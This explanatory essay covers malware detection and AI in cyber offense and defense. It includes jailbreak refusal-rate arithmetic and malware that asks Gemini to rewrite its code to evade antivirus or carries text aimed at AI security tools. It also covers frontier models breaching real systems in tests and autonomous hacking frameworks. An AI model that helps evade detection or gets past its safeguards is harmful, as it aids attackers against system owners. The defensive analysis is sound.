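An attacker who gets in through an unpatched flaw usually wants to run a program on the victim's machine, as in the WannaCry attack. Other attackers trick someone into opening the program. Malware is a program written to do harm, and antivirus products try to recognize it before it does damage. Attackers now use generative models to write malware, and defenders use them to analyze suspicious files.

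### How detectors recognize malware

The oldest method is the signature, a pattern that identifies malware already seen. The simplest signature is a hash of the whole file. A match is almost certainly right, but changing one character of the file produces a different hash. Vendors also use looser patterns, such as a distinctive stretch of code, which still match after small changes to the file.

A classifier learns from a large collection of labeled files to tell harmful programs from clean ones. It examines a file without running it, using measurements called features, such as the file's size, how random its bytes look and who signed it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for malware classifiers, describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers. A classifier can recognize new malware that resembles earlier malware. It gives each file a score, and the vendor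 decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

Behavior monitoring tracks what a program does as it runs and stops it if, for example, it begins encrypting every document on the machine. Attackers can rewrite a program's code more easily than they can change what it has to do, so behavior is harder to disguise. But monitoring only works once the program has started, so vendors also run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated test machine where they can do no harm.

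### An opponent who chooses last

A password strength meter predicts the choices of people who are not trying to defeat it, whereas a malware detector faces an attacker who chooses a file after the detector is released and can easily replace that file if the detector catches it.

Joyce and colleagues' classifier missed about 5.5% of the malware in its main test. If each new version of an attacker's program had an independent 5.5% chance of getting through, the attacker would need about 18 versions on average (1/0.055). If the vendor improved the classifier until it missed only 1%, the attacker would need 100. But if a language model made each version ten times cheaper to write, those 100 versions would cost as much as ten did before, which is less than the original 18 cost. Real versions of one program resemble each other, so a detector that catches the first will probably catch most of the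 rest, and the attacker would need more attempts than these estimates suggest. Detectors that also watch behavior make evasion harder still.

Hu and Tan (2017) reported in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* that malware samples generated by a GAN, the type of model PassGAN uses, cut the detection rate of machine-learning classifiers to nearly zero.

Malware verdicts are also harder to check than password guesses, which can be checked immediately against a stolen hash. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* points out that malware classification has no automatic test and relies on expert review. Many features of a file, such as protection against reverse engineering, occur in both harmful and legitimate software. A detector's mistakes can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and the labels that classifiers learn from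 are themselves judgments.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because most files are harmless, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company's computers receive 1 million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

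In general, if a share b of the files is malicious, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, then

share of alarms that are real = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

| Malware caught | Clean files flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
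| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Catching every malicious file barely raises the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten raises it from 8% to 47%. Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Microsoft's Defender products scan more than a billion devices a month. If they scanned one new clean file on each device every month, a rate of 0.1% would produce more than a million false alarms a month.

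A malware detector can't flag doubtful cases as freely as a password strength meter can, because a false alarm can block a program that people need for their work or take up an analyst's afternoon. Attackers know that vendors have to keep false alarms rare, and they usually lose little when a version of their program fails.

### What a 94% detection rate leaves out

Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 from more than 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products and reports their results. The researchers trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the following 12. It detected 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean files.

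Half the files in that test were malicious. At the rate used above, one malicious file in a thousand, fewer than 9% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

The labels also make the test somewhat easy. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it on a later scan, and as clean if none did. They discarded the files in between, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Malware that no product flagged would count as clean.

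The researchers also tested the classifier on two harder sets of files. One contained malware families (groups of related programs) that were absent from the training files. The other contained 6,315 files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first and at least five recognized a month or more later. The scores in the table summarize how well a classifier catches malware without raising false alarms, with 1 being perfect.

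| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all files in the test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary malware from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every product first missed | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

Part of the drop in the last two rows comes from the rarity of malware in those tests, where the researchers mixed a few thousand malicious files with 303,000 clean ones. But rarity can't explain most of the fall to 0.572, because the new families were even rarer and the classifier scored 0.899 on them. The files that had fooled other products were evidently hard for this classifier too. They came from all 64 weeks, so the classifier had trained on other malware from the same period as most of them. Evasive files from after the training period might be even harder to detect.

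The researchers used a basic, untuned classifier and expect others to improve on it. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) found that classifiers trained on one mix of public datasets did substantially worse on another collection, which contained many files with deliberately obscured code. Adding that collection to the training data made the classifiers worse at recognizing files in a third, much larger dataset. A vendor that trains its detector on disguised malware may therefore lose some accuracy on ordinary malware.

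Public benchmarks are also dual-use. The people who created the first EMBER dataset, released in 2018, sampled the papers citing it and sorted them with help from an OpenAI model. About 36% were about defense and 18% about attacks on machine-learning systems, such as evading malware classifiers. Some of the attack papers presumably helped vendors find weaknesses, so the two-to-one ratio doesn't measure who gained.

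### Project Ire

When other tools don't show whether a file is harmful, a specialist reverse engineers it, working out what the code does from the finished program. This can take hours, and Microsoft describes its experts as overloaded and prone to burnout. In August 2025 the company announced Project Ire, an AI agent that does this work. Its language models direct analysis tools, including decompilers, which turn a program back into something close to readable source code. The agent examines the program one function at a time, records the evidence for each finding and gives a verdict. A separate tool checks the claims in its report against that evidence.

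Microsoft reported two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the agent caught.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Clean files flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public set of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows work with hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used, so the language models may have been trained on descriptions of some of them. Microsoft ruled that out in the harder test by using only files created after the models' training ended. Its other automated systems had failed to classify any of these files, which were waiting for human experts.

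Both precision figures depend on the share of test files that were malicious. Microsoft did not give that share, but the three rates in each row imply that it was slightly over half. On that estimate, the hard test contained about 2,200 malicious files. Ire caught roughly 570 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 clean ones, leaving the rest to the experts.

If Ire had the driver test's error rates on the million files in the earlier example, it would flag 830 malicious files and 19,980 clean ones. Its precision would fall from 0.98 to 0.04. It is much more useful as a second check on files that a cheaper detector has already flagged. Suppose it examined the 10,890 alarms from the first detector:

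| Error rates taken from | Malicious files still flagged | Clean files still flagged | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No second check | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Driver test | 747 | 200 | 79% |
| Hard files | 234 | 400 | 37% |

The result depends heavily on whether the flagged files resemble the drivers or the hard files. The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because one may be more likely to flag a clean file that the other has flagged. When Ire wrongly dismisses an alarm, it discards malware that the first detector had caught.

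Ire was also the first reverse engineer at Microsoft, human or machine, to produce evidence strong enough to justify automatically blocking one particular state-grade malware sample. Microsoft planned to use Ire in Defender under the name Binary Analyzer.

Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a case from 2026. LOTUSLITE is a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider remote control of a computer. The security company Acronis had published a description of it with the hashes of known copies. Microsoft's researchers found a variant with a different hash and different file names. On 28 May, only one of 72 products on VirusTotal flagged it. Ire classified it as malicious in a single run without human hints, and its account of the program's behavior matched Acronis's. This supports the idea that behavior is harder to change than appearance. The case can't be used to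 update the 2025 precision and recall figures, because the researchers found the file by searching for programs that behaved like LOTUSLITE and so already suspected it.

The variant also contained the name of a hacker group in plain text. Microsoft warns that such text can bias a language model's verdict, though Ire did not attribute the file to anyone. Unlike a classifier that counts bytes, an agent that reads a program interprets the meaning of text written by the attacker.

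### Malware that calls a language model

Attackers can use a language model to write malware, or build malware that queries one at runtime. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five AI-related malware families. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine, was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. It requested commands from an openly available model, then ran them to collect documents.

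PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental families, asked Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus products would not recognize it. It was partly unfinished, and the version Google examined could not break into anything. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) described all five families as unimpressive and easy to detect. The title is too strong for the three families that attackers had already used, although Google's list doesn't show that they worked better than ordinary malware. One of those three contained text meant to get past AI-based security tools, a danger that Microsoft later raised.

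Malware that depends on a company's model lets that company interfere. Google disabled the accounts behind the PROMPTFLUX malware and used what it learned to make Gemini refuse similar requests. Nobody can do the same when attackers run the model themselves. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google found in 2026 that a China-linked group breaking into American medical facilities had hosted its own model on hijacked cloud computers.

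Google's reports in 2026 describe wider use. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had become more productive at developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. Its May edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that uses Gemini to work out how to operate the victim's phone. Google disabled the accounts involved and found no copies in its app store. The same edition describes two malware families, used against Ukrainian organizations, that contain AI-written code meant to disguise their purpose, and calls such efforts "often experimental". The latest edition, published on 16 November, focuses more on teams of AI agents that take part in intrusions than on malware.

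The best count of how much of this malware reaches anyone comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August 2026 it reported on 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, ranging from programs partly written by a model to ordinary malware posing as a popular AI app. The researchers looked for the samples' hashes in records from the computers their company protects and found only 12, or 3%. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, many of the others were demonstrations by researchers, and some were test files that organizations had uploaded while checking their own defenses.

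The methods that catch conventional malware flagged all 12 samples. Seven were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe a language model helped to write. The developer compiled all seven within six days. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organizations. Its digital signature kept it from arousing suspicion at first, so the product may not have stopped it everywhere in time.

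Unit 42's result is good evidence against the idea that AI had already made malware undetectable, but the study has two gaps. Somebody had already identified all 405 samples, so malware that nobody has noticed could not be among them. The study also searched by hash, which finds only exact copies. If attackers use AI to make a new version for each victim, the version that a researcher collects will not match the one on the victim's computer. The study would then undercount the advantage that SecurityWeek credits to AI, the speed with which attackers can build and vary their tools.

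Counting AI-written malware may soon be impossible. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, most new malware will have some connection to a model, even if nothing in the file shows it.

### Shared scanners and public strength meters

VirusTotal gives defenders a wide view of new malware. A company that is unsure about a file can have about 70 products check it at once. Researchers can search for variants of a known family, as Microsoft did with LOTUSLITE, and Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal to build a benchmark. An attacker could also submit a file and learn which products detect it.

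An attacker can also learn from a password strength meter that runs in the browser without the site finding out, but submitting malware to a shared scanner puts the file where defenders can find it. Once a vendor has written a detection for the file, its product usually updates automatically.

The LOTUSLITE variant shows how quickly that can happen. A week after Microsoft's researchers found it, seven of 70 products, including Microsoft's, flagged it, up from one of 72. Several of the best-known products still missed it, though these verdicts were on the file alone, and some products might have detected the program by its behavior on a customer's machine.

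EMBER2024 includes a set of files that every antivirus product on the scanning service missed at first and at least five detected in a later scan. Joyce and colleagues chose the files because they were detected later, so the set can't be used to estimate how often evasive malware gets caught. It does show that evasion can be temporary, which may be enough for attackers who need a program to work for only a few days.

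No published count shows how often attackers test their files on shared scanners, or how often a submission leads to a detection that protects somebody. Closing these scanners would probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Defenders would lose their shared view of submitted files, while an attacker who owns a copy of an antivirus product could still test files against it without showing them to other vendors.

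## Frontier AI models: who gets the capability first

Researchers built most of the password guessers and malware classifiers to do one job each. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, can help with all of those jobs. The password pattern partly applies here too, since an attacker and a defender can ask the same model to find a way into the same network, and the defender still has to make the repairs afterwards.

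A general model is harder to defend against than a dedicated password guesser because it improves many kinds of attack at once. A site can counter better guessing by using a slower hash function or requiring stronger passwords, but an attacker who fails to guess a password can still use a frontier model for phishing or to look for an unpatched server.

A password model such as PassGAN only produces a list of guesses, which somebody has to run. An agent built on a frontier model can try something, read the error message and try something else. This makes even testing it risky, which was not a concern with PassGAN. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models built by Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ended up inside real computer systems during security tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed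 credentials.

The difference that most favors defenders is that the maker can withhold the model. Muffett could not recall Crack once people had downloaded it, and neither could Carnegie Mellon recall its neural network. Most frontier models run on their makers' computers, so the maker can refuse a request, close an account or decline to sell access at all. A maker loses this control once people download the model, just as a website can limit guesses at its login page but not against a stolen file of hashes.

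### Two forms of staged access

Staged access means giving a capable model to vetted defenders before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic did this with a whole model in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the organizations in Project Glasswing.

OpenAI instead gives different users different levels of access. In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra publicly with safeguards that limit its help with hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), approved security users can get a more permissive version through a program called Daybreak, and OpenAI still monitors how they use it. People who want broader access must go through extra vetting.

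The safeguards are imperfect, but they have improved. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. OpenAI reports that on its collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get one request past Astra (1/0.085) and two or three to get one past Sol (1/0.41). Now suppose the company closes an account after five attempts. The chance of getting at least one request through is

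- Astra: 1 − 0.915⁵ = 36%
- Sol: 1 − 0.59⁵ = 93%

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it. The attacker can also open another account, and a whole intrusion takes many requests. But as with online guessing, limiting attempts makes a moderate barrier much stronger. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

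Staged access also has drawbacks for defenders. An engineer testing a hospital's network asks much the same questions as an intruder, so a cautious model will refuse some requests from each. A company with no security staff is unlikely to apply for vetted access and would have nobody to use it. The AI company also decides who counts as a defender, and outsiders mostly have to trust its account of the results, as Schneier complained about Glasswing.

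### What a head start is worth

A head start helps only if defenders use it to finish repairs. Suppose vetted defenders find a flaw on the day they get a new model. Developers need m days to release a fix, and after that the number of unpatched machines halves every h days. If attackers get an equally good model L days after the defenders did, the share of machines still open to them is

share exposed = (1/2)^((L − m)/h), when L is at least m

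With a half-life of 30 days, this gives:

| Head start | Fix released after 30 days | Fix released after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 25% | 100% |
| 180 days | 3% | 12.5% |
| 360 days | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

Only the difference between L and m matters, so releasing a fix a day sooner helps exactly as much as withholding the model for another day. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that, for open-source software, most of the possible improvement would come from faster fixes.

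The example makes staged access look more effective than it is, because an attacker with a much weaker model can work from the published patch. The head start on that flaw ends when the fix comes out, even if the strongest model stays private for another year.

### The test of 1 December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the best public evidence of what these models can do without restrictions. It builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in.

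On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

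| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row also leave some doubt about how reliable the model is, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still solve all 12 in about one in 20 such tests (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

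Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its ranges before, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The institute switched off the safeguards, so the results don't describe the product that the public can buy. They come closer to what an attacker could do after stealing the model.
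- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but the institute considers that they in effect began with a foothold inside.

The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. They had no internet access. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show the most a model can do.

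The setup error weakens the evidence that the models can break in from outside, but it matters less for what they did once inside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version. The lack of a security team in the test probably matters more than the error. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved all of the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of the tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion tasks, the score rose only from 51% to 52%. The new models may therefore be much better at getting through a network than at doing so unnoticed, and Zero Energy didn't test whether they would be detected.

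Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, whereas the institute describes Zero Energy, which the same model beat in every run it finished, as a hardened network. The two presumably define "hardened" differently. The definition matters because one of OpenAI's two tests for its top cyber risk level, "Critical", is whether a model can devise and carry out new attacks "against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. The institute says its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models.

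At the median price, attacking 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $16,800. A company with vetted access could run the same test on its own network every month for about $2,000 a year, far less than it would pay a human team. It would still have to pay for the repairs, as an administrator who ran SATAN in 1995 did.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

The attacks that officials described in the autumn needed much less. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software in which a language model runs hacking tools and chooses the next step. Developers wrote these frameworks for red teaming, in which a company has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Like Crack, they are useful to both defenders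 and attackers.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. They were faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

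The best-known framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) traces its spread. Artex came out as open-source software in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. The code was no longer on GitHub after 8 October, but a search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) had first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers and red teams, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it suggests that the code was removed too late to matter much.

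On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-automated attacks had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for all AI.) The attackers used AI for every stage from scouting a network to copying data out of it, though people still chose the targets and supervised. The signs the FBI told administrators to look for included the word "artex" in file names and web requests, evidently because some attackers had not renamed the tool.

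The size of the increase is unknown. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports only that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Any count would also depend on which attacks look automated, because investigators can easily recognize an attacker who leaves Artex's name in the traffic but may never identify one who quietly uses a model to plan the work.

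The timing is also puzzling. On 3 November, the NCSC's annual report warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that vendors were fixing record numbers of flaws, with more than a thousand patched in the Linux kernel in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency was describing a rise that had begun in September. Victims' reports may have arrived late. Or the two statements may concern different flaws, with AI helping vendors find new ones while attackers used old ones. If so, the newly found flaws had not yet caused the rise in attacks, and keeping frontier models private would have done little to prevent it.

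### Models that nobody can withhold

The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available frameworks and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers can use either the open models or the resellers to get around staged access.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Its maker can't see users' requests or close their accounts, and a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialized knowledge. The agencies that ran the test concluded that Kimi K3 could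 attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

The consulting firm Booz Allen scored 18 models on what they did in simulated attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* gives these results, among others:

| Model | Weights public? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos | No | 80 |
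| Grok-4.5 | No | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 36 |

Mythos was far ahead, and it was the only model to break in from outside without a stolen credential. The open-weight models came close to several of the other closed models. Withholding therefore kept Mythos well ahead of the open models, but gave the models just behind it almost no lead.

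The ranking also depended on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, but the order changed when Booz Allen paired it with inexpensive attack software. An AI company can restrict its model, but it cannot control the attack software that other people write. An attacker with a middling model and good software may be more dangerous than one would expect from the model's score.

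Resellers weaken an AI company's control over who uses its hosted models. A reseller gets access, legitimately or by theft, and sells it to people the company would have turned away. Because the company sees only the reseller's accounts, it can't reliably apply stricter rules to high-risk users. It can still refuse individual requests and cut off resellers it detects.

In 2025 Lohn described three ways that access might develop: a few organizations might keep the best models to themselves, they might sell access without being able to police how the models are used, or capable models might spread too widely for anyone to restrict. By late 2026 all three had happened, at different levels of capability. Lohn also noted that a better model brings no benefit if the task is simple enough for a worse one. Most of the autumn's attacks, which used known weaknesses, were that simple.

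### Weaknesses that a patch may not cure

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

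Heartbleed was a mistake in one program, and a corrected version removed it. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, even if its programmers made no mistakes, so the method has to be replaced everywhere. The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. These use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now but are now aiming for the first half of 2027. If two such wealthy companies need months, organizations that take 43 days to install an ordinary patch will probably need years.

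Migration can't protect data that has already leaked. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages could read them after learning to break the encryption, just as a thief can keep guessing the passwords behind an old file of hashes.

The statement names no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell how far the damage might spread. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods, which suggests that the weaknesses lie there and that password hashing is unaffected. Passkeys may be at risk, because they are safe only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the public one. Many passkeys use elliptic curves, as Bitcoin's signatures do, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't specify whether elliptic curves are affected.

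Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies are restricting access to the research, which is staged access applied to knowledge instead of a model. The secrecy harms defenders less than it would with a software flaw, because the advice is the same whichever method is weak. But it makes it harder to decide which systems to move first, and the official warnings don't help much. The Rupture Brief contrasts two government notices of 2 December. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The site also objects that this knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

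The companies answer that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. Both points are reasonable, but if another laboratory could find the same weaknesses, as these two did separately, it's unclear how much time secrecy gives defenders.

### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Lohn finds no single answer to this question. He collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders, nine that it favors attackers, and 48 further claims about the nature of the conflict, then assesses how AI would change each one. He lists 44 expected effects, some helping each side, and calls the assessments preliminary. Later events are relevant to several of the 18 arguments.

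| Argument in Lohn's collection | Favors | Evidence from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack takes time | Defense | Weaker: the median time to solve Zero Energy fell from 42.6 to 15.4 hours between two versions of Astra |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense | Weaker: one person can run many agents cheaply |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defense | Holding for now: the NCSC found the autumn's attacks easy to detect |
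| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defense | Holding, but slow: replacing cryptography takes months even for AI companies |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Offense | Stronger: defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can |

The last row gives the view of Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. Chismon expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough. In September, he quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An attacker can let an agent act on its own and accept that it will sometimes crash a server, but a defender who does the same on a hospital's network may stop the hospital from working.

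The evidence fits Lohn's refusal to generalize, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also left open which side would gain more. Refusing to generalize isn't much help to someone deciding where to spend money, but Lohn reasonably replies that the aim is to push the balance towards defense wherever it now stands. The table suggests where to push. Monitoring is more valuable against noisy attacks, so it looks like a good investment in 2026, though it may become a worse one if the frameworks get stealthier.

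Officials and researchers who are more hopeful about defense don't deny the short-term danger. The AI Security Institute and the NCSC have worked together on how defenders could use AI, and the institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* mentions hardening systems and improving threat detection. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that automation does the most harm before defenders adapt. It cites Metasploit, sqlmap and Burp Suite as precedents. These hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s, but serious defenders used them as well as attackers, and they became standard tools.

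That history is accurate, and Crack and SATAN fit it too, but it covers only what serious defenders did. Nineteen months after SATAN's release, Farmer still found a known and easily exploited flaw on about 31% of prominent sites. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Computer Weekly that the most worrying development was that new actors were gaining access to powerful cyber capabilities. Google's use of Metasploit does not protect an organization that survived the 2000s because few people bothered to attack it.

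The idea of a transition also assumes that the tools stop changing long enough for defenders to catch up. The institute meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but a model solved it the first time anyone used it. The institute sees no sign that progress is slowing.

The better argument for defenders in the long run comes from what Lohn calls hard limits, which no amount of intelligence can get around. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3.2 × 10²¹, possibilities, and an attacker has to try half of them on average. At ten billion guesses a second, that takes about 5,100 years. A better model doesn't help, because a random password has no patterns to learn. Programmers can also prove mathematically that some software meets its specification, which leaves defenders with the smaller job of protecting the assumptions behind the proof, such as reliable hardware.

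Lohn warned that most encryption in use has no proof of security and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could break it. A year later, two companies found weaknesses in some of it. Post-quantum standards also rest on problems that experts believe are hard but nobody has proved to be hard, so switching to them removes the known weaknesses but does not guarantee security. Even the 5,100-year figure holds only if the hash function has no shortcut.

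If AI keeps improving, the limits should matter more, because attackers will find the easy routes and defenders can close them. Defenders benefit only after replacing old software, old encryption and passwords that people made up.
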